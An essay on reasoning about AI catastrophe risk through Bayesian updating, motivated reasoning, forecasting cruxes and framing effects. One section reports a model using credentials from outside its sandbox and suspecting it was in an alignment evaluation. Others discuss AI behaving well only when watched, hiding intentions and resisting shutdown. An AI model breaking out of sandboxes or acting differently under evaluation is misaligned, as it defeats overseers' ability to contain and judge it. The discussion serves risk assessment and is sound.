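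If fear made Ruth take bad news seriously, she may have gone back to dismissing it in April. If fear kept her from absorbing good news, part of the drop in her estimate may reflect evidence she should have counted in January. She can't tell which happened from her feelings, but old notes on what she read might help.

### Trusting a message because it is welcome

Most of these experiments are hard to interpret because the news is informative, so people with different starting beliefs should respond differently. Thaler (2022) avoids this problem in *The Fake News Effect* by sending people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source.

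In one question, participants see the American murder and manslaughter rate for 2008, 54 per million, and guess the rate for 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They give their median guess, the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then get a message saying that the answer is higher or lower than their guess. The message comes from a source chosen at random, either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants don't know which source sent it, and have to say how likely it is that it was True News.

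Suppose a woman guesses 50 and the message is "greater". By her own account, there is a 50% chance that the answer is above 50, in which case True News would send this message, and a 50% chance that it is below 50, in which case Fake News would. The message is equally likely from either source, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should trust it as much as before. The same goes for "less". This holds for any starting belief, because the message is always relative to her own guess.

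The 897 participants who preferred one political party to the other rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The result held up in a new sample a year later. Ratings on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. On political questions, participants even trusted Fake News more than True News, because Fake News messages always placed the answer further in the direction of their existing error.

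If the ratings centre on 50%, a 9-point gap means that the odds were multiplied by about 1.2 for a welcome message and divided by about 1.2 for an unwelcome one. Ruth would need more than seven shifts of that size to get from 30% to 10% without any evidence.

She could try the design on herself. Sam would collect questions about AI safety with numerical answers and record her median guess for each. Sam would then tell her whether the answer was above or below her guess, after tossing a coin to decide whether to tell the truth. If she trusted the comforting messages more, that would be a sign of motivated reasoning. But with only one person, the results would be noisy. Based on a rough scaling of Thaler's error, forty questions would leave an uncertainty of about 8 points, nearly as large as the effect she was looking for.

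Thaler also tested whether good news is enough to produce this bias when no party or self-image is at stake. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, more than 1,500 people took part in experiments on subjects such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness, and they showed no tendency to favour the happier answer. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics and self-image.

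Climate change may be a closer comparison, since it threatens everyone, including the person making the estimate. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025) showed people 20 harmful consequences of warming and the scientific projection for each. They found no reliable bias among 109 people but a small one toward good news among 604, of whom 47.2% responded more to good news and 32.7% more to bad. Halfway through, some participants watched part of a talk by Sharot about this bias, but neither this nor the other videos reliably changed how people updated.

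So Ruth's wish for a safe world may distort her reading less than one would expect. Her loyalties may distort it more, if she has begun to think of herself as one of the sensible people who don't panic about AI.

### A ledger for news

The main idea of these experiments is to decide how much weight a piece of news deserves before knowing whether it is welcome. Ruth can do the same with a written ledger.

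1. She chooses her sources and a period in advance, and lists every item they carried about AI risk. Several stories about one event count as one item.
2. Sam hides the results. For each item, Ruth looks only at the method and writes down how likely each possible result would be if a catastrophe is coming, and if it isn't.
3. Sam reveals the result, and Ruth applies the ratio that she has already written down.
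4. She asks whether she would have accepted the same method if the result had gone the other way.

If Sam is busy, she can still rate the method before the direction, though she will have to be stricter with herself in the last step.

Surprise matters when rating an item's strength. If Ruth was almost sure to see the item either way, its ratio is close to 1, however vivid it is. Carlsmith describes opening a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated village and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt, at a gut level, that we were more likely to be living in a simulation. But he would already have said that such a paper was very likely to appear, and a friend had predicted much the same thing months before.

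### Two results about Claude Mythos 5.2

Two reports from late 2026 concern the same model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that the model was supposed to stay inside. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's test, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

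The fall from 39% to 3.1% is comforting, and it cuts the odds of breaking out by a factor of about 20. Ruth should cut her estimate of catastrophe by much less. Her update depends on how much likelier such a fall is in a safe world than in a dangerous one, and one model's conduct in one test can't make that ratio anywhere near 20. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, had scored a similar 3.3%, so if Ruth had already counted that result, she should have partly expected this one.

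The second result makes the first less reassuring, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that Mythos 5.2 would behave well outside tests, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% if it would and 12% if it wouldn't, which averages to her overall estimate of 10%. These figures and the others in the table are only for illustration.

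| | If the model rarely suspects a test | If it nearly always does |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a low score if it behaves well outside tests | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a low score if it doesn't | 20% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a low score | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Ruth's 50% that it behaves well becomes | 82% | 60% |
| Her 10% for catastrophe becomes | 8.7% | 9.6% |

A model's suspicion is only weak evidence of catastrophe on its own. It mainly weakens the low score as evidence, so Ruth has to go back and lower the weight she gave that score. If she instead entered the two results separately, one as good news and one as bad, she might let them cancel and feel that she had been fair.

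How much she should change it is debatable. The 96% comes from a different test and an earlier version, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. But Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose the sandbox score had risen from 3.1% to 39%. If Ruth would have objected that a deliberately weakened sandbox is artificial, she has to make the same objection to the fall. An alarmed reader should imagine that the model had suspected a test in only 4% of cases. If they would have said the model was hiding its suspicions, neither result could have reassured them.

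Ruth can accept the same method whichever way the result comes out and still give the two results different weights. On her figures for a suspicious model, a high score has a 10% chance if the model behaves well outside tests and a 40% chance if it doesn't. A high score would therefore multiply the odds that the model misbehaves outside tests by 4, while a low score would divide them by only 1.5. Misbehaving while suspecting a test is more informative than behaving well. She should be prepared to move further on the bad result, and this is not bias, because she also thinks the bad result is less likely.

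### Whether observations can comfort

Carlsmith once overheard someone say that arguments for concern about AI could be empirical, but arguments for comfort had to rest on reasoning alone. This can't be right as a rule about evidence. If a model taking credentials is evidence of danger, then conservation of expected evidence implies that a model leaving them alone is at least slight evidence of safety.

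The remark might still be a fair impression of the news. Alarming observations tend to be events, while comforting ones often consist of nothing going wrong, and nobody publishes a story about that. Suppose each month in which millions of people use AI without serious harm favours safety by a ratio of just 1.02. Each month would barely change the estimate, but three years of them would halve the odds of catastrophe. Unless Ruth's ledger includes such months, it will be biased towards alarm however carefully she rates each story.

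Some reassuring evidence also comes from events. Carlsmith himself says the world has been slightly more sympathetic to worries about AI than some pessimists expected. It is just as much a mistake to let only good news move the estimate, as someone does when they count every quiet year as evidence of safety and dismiss every bad test result as "just a lab experiment."

### When the news really is one-sided

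Even a fair reader may revise their estimate in the same direction many times in a row, because good and bad news don't have to come in equal amounts. If AI is becoming more dangerous, most of the news should be bad. Carlsmith calls it a red flag when someone who thinks doom unlikely keeps getting more worried, but allows that some reasonable views predict this.

A simple calculation shows roughly how strong a warning sign this is. Suppose each item has a 60% chance of being alarming if a catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if one isn't. If Ruth starts at 10%, she should expect five alarming items in a row less than 2% of the time, and such a run should raise her estimate to 46%. But this assumes the items are independent, and they often aren't. Five alarming stories may all follow from one fact, such as a sudden jump in what models can do. In that case the run is much less surprising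 and should raise her estimate much less.

To judge whether Ruth is biased, it is therefore better to count how often she changed a rating after Sam revealed the result than to rely on the direction of the entries, which is a poor guide. Suppose she marked down six of eight alarming items at that stage and only one of eight comforting ones. She could still be right about all seven, but she should be able to give a reason for each that is as specific as her reason for marking down the sandbox score.

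## Was it said beforehand what would change the estimate?

Ruth had to rate a news item in her ledger before she knew its result. She has even less room to adjust her reasoning if she names an observation months ahead and writes down how each outcome would affect her estimate.

Suppose she learns that researchers have failed to build a reliable test for hidden goals in AI systems. She can stay calm by saying that nobody expected success so soon, but if they had succeeded, she could have called it a breakthrough. Either result would reassure her, as with the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. If she wrote down beforehand how each result would change her estimate, she could see that she was treating both as reassuring.

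### Writing down both answers

Ruth needs an event that will clearly have happened or not by a fixed date. She then estimates how likely it is if a catastrophe is coming and how likely it is if one isn't.

In January, at 30%, she might have written that by 31 March outside researchers would publish a test that finds deliberately planted hidden goals in AI models from three companies, at least nine times in ten. She gives this a probability of 0.3 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.6 if it isn't, because hidden goals are probably easier to find in a world that turns out safe. The rest is arithmetic:

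chance that it happens = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51

estimate if it happens = 0.09 / 0.51 = 17.6%

estimate if it doesn't = 0.21 / 0.49 = 42.9%

The two estimates average 30% when each is weighted by its probability. Ruth is about as likely to end up more worried as less worried, and by a similar amount.

Now suppose she writes nothing down, lowers her estimate to 17.6% if the test appears, and leaves it at 30% if it doesn't. Her estimate will then average 23.7%, so her way of updating builds in a drop of about six points before the researchers have done anything.

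She can still cheat when she chooses the probabilities, for example by picking good news that is nearly certain. But if those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, her estimate falls only to 29.1% when the news arrives and rises to 68% when it doesn't. She could also make ten such forecasts and remember only the four that came out well, so Sam should keep the full list.

### Two groups look for their cruxes

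In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. It asked them to find their cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their estimates (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

Eleven of the participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, and two specialists. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, arguing online and in video calls. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into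 questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. They asked everyone how likely each event was and, if it happened, how likely an existential catastrophe would be by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The groups barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding was not the reason.

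The crux that would do most to bring the two groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar organisation would conclude that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair with one person from each group, the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

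Most of this narrowing would come from METR finding no such abilities, which would lower the median worried participant's estimate from 25% to 22.8%. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but sceptics thought this finding only 1% likely. They had to think it unlikely, because under conservation of expected evidence someone at 0.1% can be at most 10% sure of ever reaching 1%.

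A deeper reason is that the groups disagreed largely about timing. The worried group's median probability for a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450, so very little that happens before 2030 could settle their disagreement about timing.

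Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6%. This makes sense for forecasting, because people one trusts usually change their minds for a reason, but it is nearly useless as a check on motivated reasoning. If Ruth's friends have talked themselves into feeling better, following her crux would lead her to lower her estimate too.

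McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They wrote 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much each answer would tell them about human extinction. The questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, offered 6.3% of the information a forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether extinction would happen, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Eight people are too few to establish a precise ranking, but Ruth could reasonably borrow from the list, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has four of the most informative questions open for public forecasts.

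### Do people update as they said they would?

Writing down a crux helps only if people then act on it, and the 2023 project contains a sign that they don't. Worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates. The median worried participant said that a US law requiring tests before release would make no difference. Yet six of the eleven lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring. Partly for this reason, one went from 60% to 30%, a 3.5-fold drop in the odds.

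Rosenberg and colleagues say this seems inconsistent. There may be a good explanation, since someone could learn more from a sudden change in public mood than from a particular law. But if the participants hadn't written down their expectations, nobody would have noticed a difference that needed explaining.

Most of the questions run until 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether forecasters update as they expected to. One question already looks settled, though the ruling is left to a panel of experts. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium problem by 2030. Sceptics gave this a 20% chance and worried participants 10%. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, that its AI agents had found.

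By the participants' own forecasts, this should change their estimates very little. The median worried participant expected their estimate to be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic expected 0.12% and 0.10%. So a typical participant who now says that the mathematics doubled their estimate is giving it far more weight than they said they would. They might reply that they had spent only ten minutes on the question, or that a solution in 2026 is more informative than one in 2029 would have been. Both are fair points and reasons to make the next forecast more carefully.

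The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides some evidence about later movement, from a different panel. When the institute repeated a question about how important a technology AI will be, about 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Even so, the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely description rose from 38% to 53%. This doesn't show what happened to their doom estimates, because people can revise their view of how powerful AI will be without revising their view of how dangerous it is.

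Opponents who work together often change their beliefs slowly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried such a collaboration reported that they or their opponent had changed a belief, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### From 2.76% to 17.42%

In June 2025 an author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on global risks, published an itemised estimate that AI had a 2.76% chance of dooming humanity by 2040. A little over a year later, the author published a new figure of 17.42%. This is the reverse of Ruth's case, and it is unusually easy to check because the author itemised the estimate.

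The author had given a probability to each of several claims that would make disaster less likely, and combined these probabilities into a 30.63% risk of disaster. Three multipliers then cut this risk by more than a factor of ten. By 2026 the author was reporting the earlier figures as 37.5% before the multipliers and 3.38% after, and the table uses those.

| Component | 2025 | 2026 | Reason given for the change |
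|---|---|---|---|
| People will spot and stop a rogue AI | 20% | 30% | Smaller incidents came first, and companies and officials paid attention |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | Lower | More capable models still did things they admitted were wrong |
| Human-level AI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | Less likely than before | Rapid progress in AI agents, mathematics and computer science |
| Risk before outside adjustments | 37.5% | 42.22% | The changes above |
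| Past predictions of doom failed | × 0.75 | Dropped | Today's warnings come from leading experts, and nobody survives an extinction to record it |
| Superforecasters see little risk | × 0.2 | 60% weight on their 0.88% | They forecast well in general but have badly underestimated AI |
| Developers and officials seem calm | × 0.6 | Dropped | Their silence had other explanations, and many have since spoken up |
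| Final estimate | 3.38% | 17.42% | |

The evidence about AI itself accounts for little of the rise. The old multipliers would have turned the new 42.22% into 3.8%, while the new method would have turned the old 37.5% into 15.5%. The author also attributes most of the increase to the change of method.

The 2025 post named no dated observations that would change its estimate, and didn't say how large any update would be. But some of its reasons implied a test. The multiplier of 0.6 was based on the apparent calm of people who build and regulate AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help pace development, so the author had good reason to drop the multiplier, which raises the estimate from 3.8% to 6.3%. The post had also predicted that people would probably miss or ignore early warnings, so it was consistent for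 the author to become more hopeful when they didn't.

The 0.75 is harder to defend as an update. The 2025 post already mentioned, as a caveat, that nobody would be around to record a past extinction. In 2026 the same point helped justify discarding the multiplier. No relevant observation came in between.

This doesn't mean that 17.42% is the worse number. The author recalls adding the multipliers because the first result "seemed far too high", and the 2.76% landed in the middle of the 1–5% range the author had held before starting. One reader suspected at the time that the multipliers would have been different if the first result had been. So the low figure may have been the motivated one, and the rise a correction. (The multipliers also belonged on the odds. Applied there, they turn 30.63% into 3.8%, not 2.76%.)

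But the new method leaves just as much freedom. The author calls the 60% weight on superforecasters largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given an estimate of 9.1%, and a weight of 40% would have given 25.7%. Someone who had grown more alarmed for other reasons could have chosen a weight to match. The author could guard against this next time by fixing the weight now and saying what would change it.

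### What makes a good indicator

Here are three observations Ruth might have chosen in January, with probabilities invented for illustration. The last column shows the size of the change, averaged over both outcomes.

| Observation | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if not | Her 30% becomes, if it happens | If it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish a reliable test for hidden goals | 30% | 60% | 17.6% | 42.9% | 12.6 points |
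| A company shuts down a model that copied itself outside the company | 20% | 8% | 51.7% | 27.1% | 5.0 points |
| AI solves another famous mathematical problem | 80% | 76% | 31.1% | 26.3% | 1.7 points |

The mathematical problem is the easiest to check and will probably produce the most news, but it hardly matters to her estimate, because powerful AI can do mathematics whether or not anyone can control it. The questions Rosenberg and colleagues found uninformative for the median member of both groups included whether AI would write successful apps and review articles by itself, and whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year.

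Capability results do matter to someone whose low estimate depends on AI progress stalling. Ruth had given a 60% chance that someone builds AI capable of a catastrophe. If rapid progress raised this to 80%, her estimate would go from 30% to 40% even if her view of safety stayed the same. She should note whether each indicator bears on how likely such an AI is or on how dangerous it would be. Otherwise, she may count a striking demonstration twice.

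An event that Ruth already expects can't raise her estimate much either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. If she agrees, the event can multiply her estimate by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43. An estimate of 10% could rise to 14.3% at most.

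Even deciding whether an event should raise or lower the estimate is difficult. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants about two AI disasters, the second worse than the first, both before 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median estimate among worried participants was that these would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37%. When the researchers asked again and recommended spending about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The disasters would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting in time. Ruth has to decide beforehand how she would count such events, because afterwards she will be able to argue for whichever answer she prefers.

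The wording needs the same care. A commenter on the forum LessWrong couldn't tell whether one criterion in the METR question, from the Forecasting Research Institute's report, meant that copies of an AI could restart one another or that the AI could break into secured computing clusters, which is far harder. Participants who expect dangerous AI may also have pictured a model defying a government, while those who don't may have pictured an event that only technically meets the criterion. Two people can then seem to disagree about the same evidence when they are picturing different events.

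Ruth should also avoid listing indicators that would all follow from the same breakthrough, just as she counts several stories about one event as a single item in her ledger. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what people would think if several events happened together, so their results for individual events can't be added up either.

### Theories that predict no warning

Some people argue that a dangerous AI would behave well until nobody could stop it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* noted an argument that the most dangerous systems will probably be good at avoiding warning shots. If they are right, years of good behaviour are weak evidence of safety. This argument isn't in itself an evasion, since people who deceive competently, such as embezzlers, also appear to behave well.

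But if such a theory's prediction fails, that has to count against the theory. Suppose Ruth divides her 30% into a 20% chance of a catastrophe that follows visible warnings and a 10% chance of one that doesn't. She puts the chance of two years without a serious incident at 30% if a catastrophe with warnings is coming, 95% if one without warnings is coming, and 80% if there is no catastrophe.

| | Now | After two quiet years | After a serious incident |
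|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with warnings | 20% | 8.4% | 49.1% |
| Catastrophe without warnings | 10% | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| No catastrophe | 70% | 78.3% | 49.1% |

Two years without an incident make the no-warning theory slightly more likely, but her total estimate falls from 30% to 21.7%. After an incident, her total rises to 50.9% and the probability of the no-warning theory falls to almost zero.

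Someone whose whole 30% rests on the no-warning theory would move in the opposite direction. On the same figures, quiet would raise their estimate to 33.7%, and an incident would lower it to 9.7%. This sounds perverse, but it is coherent as long as an incident really would relieve them. If they would treat quiet as ominous and an incident as proof, nothing can reassure them, and they are reasoning like the judges at the witch trials.

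The writer who gave the 17.42% estimate was consistent. They had taken seriously the fear that AI would go from harmless to lethal in one jump, and when smaller incidents came first, they raised the estimated chance of stopping a rogue system from 20% to 30%. They went too far in saying that the year had disproven a sudden jump, because a later, more capable system might still hide its intentions better.

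A no-warning theory can also predict things that are visible now. If dangerous systems will behave well only while they think people are watching, today's models might already act differently when they suspect a test, and researchers can look for that. Someone who can't name any such observation may still be right, but their credence rests entirely on argument. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested a useful check for such arguments, which is whether the people who rely on them trust similar reasoning on other subjects. If they trust it only on AI, it may be special pleading.

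People can protect comforting theories in the same way. Someone who believes that companies will fix each problem as it appears can treat every incident as one more problem that will be fixed. They should say in advance how serious an incident would have to be, or how long it would have to go unfixed, to make them doubt the theory.

### Evidence that nobody listed

One objection is that the most important evidence may be something nobody thought of. Ruth can't list a discovery before anyone has imagined it, and she would be foolish to ignore it because it wasn't on her list. Bayes' rule applies to evidence whether or not she predicted it.

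Ruth should count surprises that weren't on her January list, but record them separately. Suppose the observations on the list justify moving her estimate from 30% to 27%, and surprises account for the rest of her fall to 10%. The surprises then need a combined likelihood ratio of 3.3 in favour of safety. She chose those ratios after seeing the news, so this is the part of her reasoning to show to someone else. Sam could describe each surprise to a friend who doesn't know Ruth's estimate, and ask how likely it would be if AI turns out to be safe and if it doesn't.

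She can't say in January what the surprises will be, but she shouldn't expect them to lower her estimate on average, just as she shouldn't expect an afternoon's thought to lower it. So if the surprises she records lower her estimate month after month, while the observations she listed in advance raise and lower it about equally, she has reason to suspect the way she scores surprises.

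## Does the estimate hold when the wording, order or audience changes?

Ruth can also check her estimate during a week when she learns nothing new about AI. Suppose Sam asks her for the risk as a percentage on Monday and as "1 in how many?" on Thursday. Her answers should match, because the wording of a question isn't evidence about AI. The order in which she meets a set of arguments isn't evidence either, nor is who is listening when she gives her number. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change her odds.

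You can apply this test without knowing the true risk. If Ruth answers 20% to one version of a question and 5% to another, her odds are 0.25 and 0.053, which differ by a factor of 4.75. Whatever odds her evidence supports, at least one answer must be off by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 4.75) or more.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction through AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten probabilities for comparison, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming American president. It then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction from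 any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI, which is 600,000 times smaller than the earlier 2%.

Most of these people probably had no definite probability in mind. They may have felt that extinction was possible but unlikely, and picked a number that looked small on the scale in front of them. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the research, one reader suggested that percentages remind people of elections and "1 in X" reminds them of lotteries. Another suspected that the list of rare events was a more likely cause than the format and, to test this, proposed showing some people the rare events as percentages and others common events, such as a die landing on 5, as "1 in X".

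An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected smaller shifts from experts, because most had settled views, and from superforecasters, because they are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect one-thousandth the size would still change an estimate 600-fold.

AI researchers' estimates seem steadier, at least when the wording changes but the answer is always a percentage. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on the question's wording. Even this gap may be partly legitimate, since one version added "within the next 100 years" and a deadline can reasonably lower an answer.

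Comparing different groups makes it harder to isolate the effect of wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted one of the researchers' questions. The median audience member chose the 40–60% band, while the researchers' median had been 5%. Any of four other differences could have contributed to this gap: the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, the question contained an extra phrase, people picked from bands instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed.

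Ruth avoids most of this by comparing her own estimates with each other. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends stating a risk in several formats at once, such as "5%, or five out of every 100 people", and warns that readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. Putting the formats side by side helps readers, but it wouldn't test Ruth's estimate because she would convert one into the other. Sam should ask for them weeks apart. If she says 10% one week and 1 in 200 another, her odds differ by a factor of 22, so at least one answer is off by a factor of at least 4.7, which is more than the change in odds when she dropped from 30% to 10%.

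### What must go wrong, and what must go right

People can also change their answer by changing how they break the question up. Carlsmith's original 5% came from multiplying the probabilities of six steps: that advanced AI becomes feasible by 2070, that people have strong incentives to build it, that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, that misaligned systems do enormous damage, that they go on to disempower humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. If all six steps were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 61%, so he could reach 5% without thinking any of them very unlikely.

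Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this method in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. People like to look reasonably uncertain about each step, and if they give each of n steps about 50%, the probabilities multiply to about 1 in 2ⁿ. The estimate then depends largely on how many steps they list. If they instead list steps that must all succeed for humanity to survive, the same caution makes disaster look almost certain.

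| Chance given to each step | Number of steps | Risk if disaster needs every step | Risk if safety needs every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 75% | 3 | 42% | 58% |
| 75% | 6 | 18% | 82% |

Carlsmith and Soares both tried more than one breakdown. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also gives Carlsmith's three-step version, which again comes to about 5%. If he had given each of the three steps his usual 61%, the total would have been 22%, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring. But he doubted that the exercise did much to remove framing effects, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. Soares gave the three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, and predicted that the six-step version would come out lower. Because he rated the steps as nearly certain, using six of them reduced the total only to 69%, a drop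 in the odds by a factor of about 1.5.

The estimate depends on the model's inputs as well as its structure. When Carlsmith put low and high estimates into his own model, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Soares's own estimate of more than 90% comes from a model of what must go right. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which he posted as So8res (2022), groups more than a dozen conditions under three headings: the state of the world must allow a safe deployment, researchers must solve the technical problem, and the organisation that reaches AGI first must behave well. He concedes that the conditions are correlated, so survival is likelier than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest.

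Correlation between steps can greatly change an estimate. Suppose six things must all go right for humanity to survive, and each has a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance of survival is 4.7%. Now suppose they all depend on whether humanity is competent, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is, each thing has a 95% chance of going right, and otherwise each has a 25% chance. Each still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all six go right is now 37%. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Here the first step has a 60% chance, the second 80% and the third 90%, because each success is evidence that humanity is competent. When the list is of things that must all go wrong for a disaster to happen, the same correction raises the estimated risk.

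Soares accepts this correction but thinks the shared factor looks bad, and cites the American government's handling of COVID-19. Carlsmith replies that some claims do need many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then encounter both lightning and a shark on New Year's Day. He also questions whether every item on a survival list is necessary. Soares's example has three requirements, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. If humanity still had a 20% chance of surviving when one or more of them failed, its overall chance would be 38%.

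Ruth should therefore write both lists, on different days. Her list of what must go wrong gives 10%: a 60% chance that someone builds AI capable of a catastrophe, and a 17% chance that it then causes one. Suppose her list of what must go right implies a risk of 35%. She should find out why the two differ rather than just average them. Perhaps the second list made her consider whether companies would notice a problem in time, which she had skipped in the first, or perhaps it included things that don't have to go right. Until she knows, she can't be very confident in either total, and she shouldn't pick the one she prefers.

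### Learning which side one is on

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one likelihood ratio after another, and the product is the same in any order. Two people who start with the same beliefs and see the same information in different orders should therefore finish with the same beliefs, even if one item changes how they interpret another. Little and Nunnari used this to test for motivated reasoning. If people learn which conclusion they would like before reading the evidence, rather than after, the wish can distort how they interpret it.

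In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans said how likely they were to vote for each of six state ballot proposals, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. For each proposal, participants then saw a short argument for or against it, and the names and parties of two politicians who supported it and two who opposed it. Every proposal had real supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as either party's cause. They randomised whether the argument or the politicians came first.

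Seeing that their own party supported a proposal, rather than opposed it, made participants about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Seeing an argument for the proposal, rather than against it, added about 5 points. The party endorsement did not have a larger effect when it came first. Its estimated effect was slightly smaller in that order, and the 95% confidence interval excluded an increase of one point. Participants rated arguments more highly when they agreed with them, but they may have done so because they sincerely trusted their own views.

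In the second study, 1,500 participants wrote a persuasive case for or against each of three proposals, with a possible bonus if theirs was convincing. The researchers assigned sides at random and told participants their side either before or after they read four pieces of information. Among those who learned their side afterwards, people who argued for a proposal ended up 7.1 points more likely to vote for it than people who argued against it. The gap was 11.8 points among those who learned their side first.

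About half of the additional gap seems to have opened while people were still reading, as if they gave more weight to information they could use. They also put more of that information into their arguments, though they didn't reliably remember it better. Little and Nunnari didn't specify these analyses in advance, so the results are only suggestive. Some of the gap may have arisen because people shifted their views once when they learned their side and again when they wrote the argument, and those who learned their side early did the two at separate times.

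Political loyalty made little difference in these studies, whereas Thaler found that it affected which messages people trusted. Thaler's questions were already political, while Little and Nunnari needed proposals that weren't associated with either party. AI risk is probably more political than those proposals but less political than Thaler's questions. Either way, Ruth has reason to ask when she began arguing for one side. If she promised in February to write something reassuring for her anxious friends, she read the later rebuttals as an advocate.

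Ruth could test herself with pairs of essays, one arguing that catastrophe is likely and one that it isn't. She would use a new pair each time, because she can read an essay for the first time only once. She would toss a coin to decide which to read first, and record her estimate after reading both. Or Sam and Tess could read the same pair in opposite orders. If order mattered, wishful thinking might not be the cause, because people also remember information better or worse depending on where it comes in a series. To test whether motive matters, Sam could assign Ruth a side to defend over dinner, sometimes before she reads and sometimes after.

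Ruth couldn't measure a small effect this way. Little and Nunnari needed about 4,500 judgments to estimate their additional 4.7 points with a standard error of 1.3. By rough scaling, twelve pairs of essays would give Ruth a standard error of about 25 points. She would learn with less effort by making a habit of finishing her reading before she agrees to defend anything.

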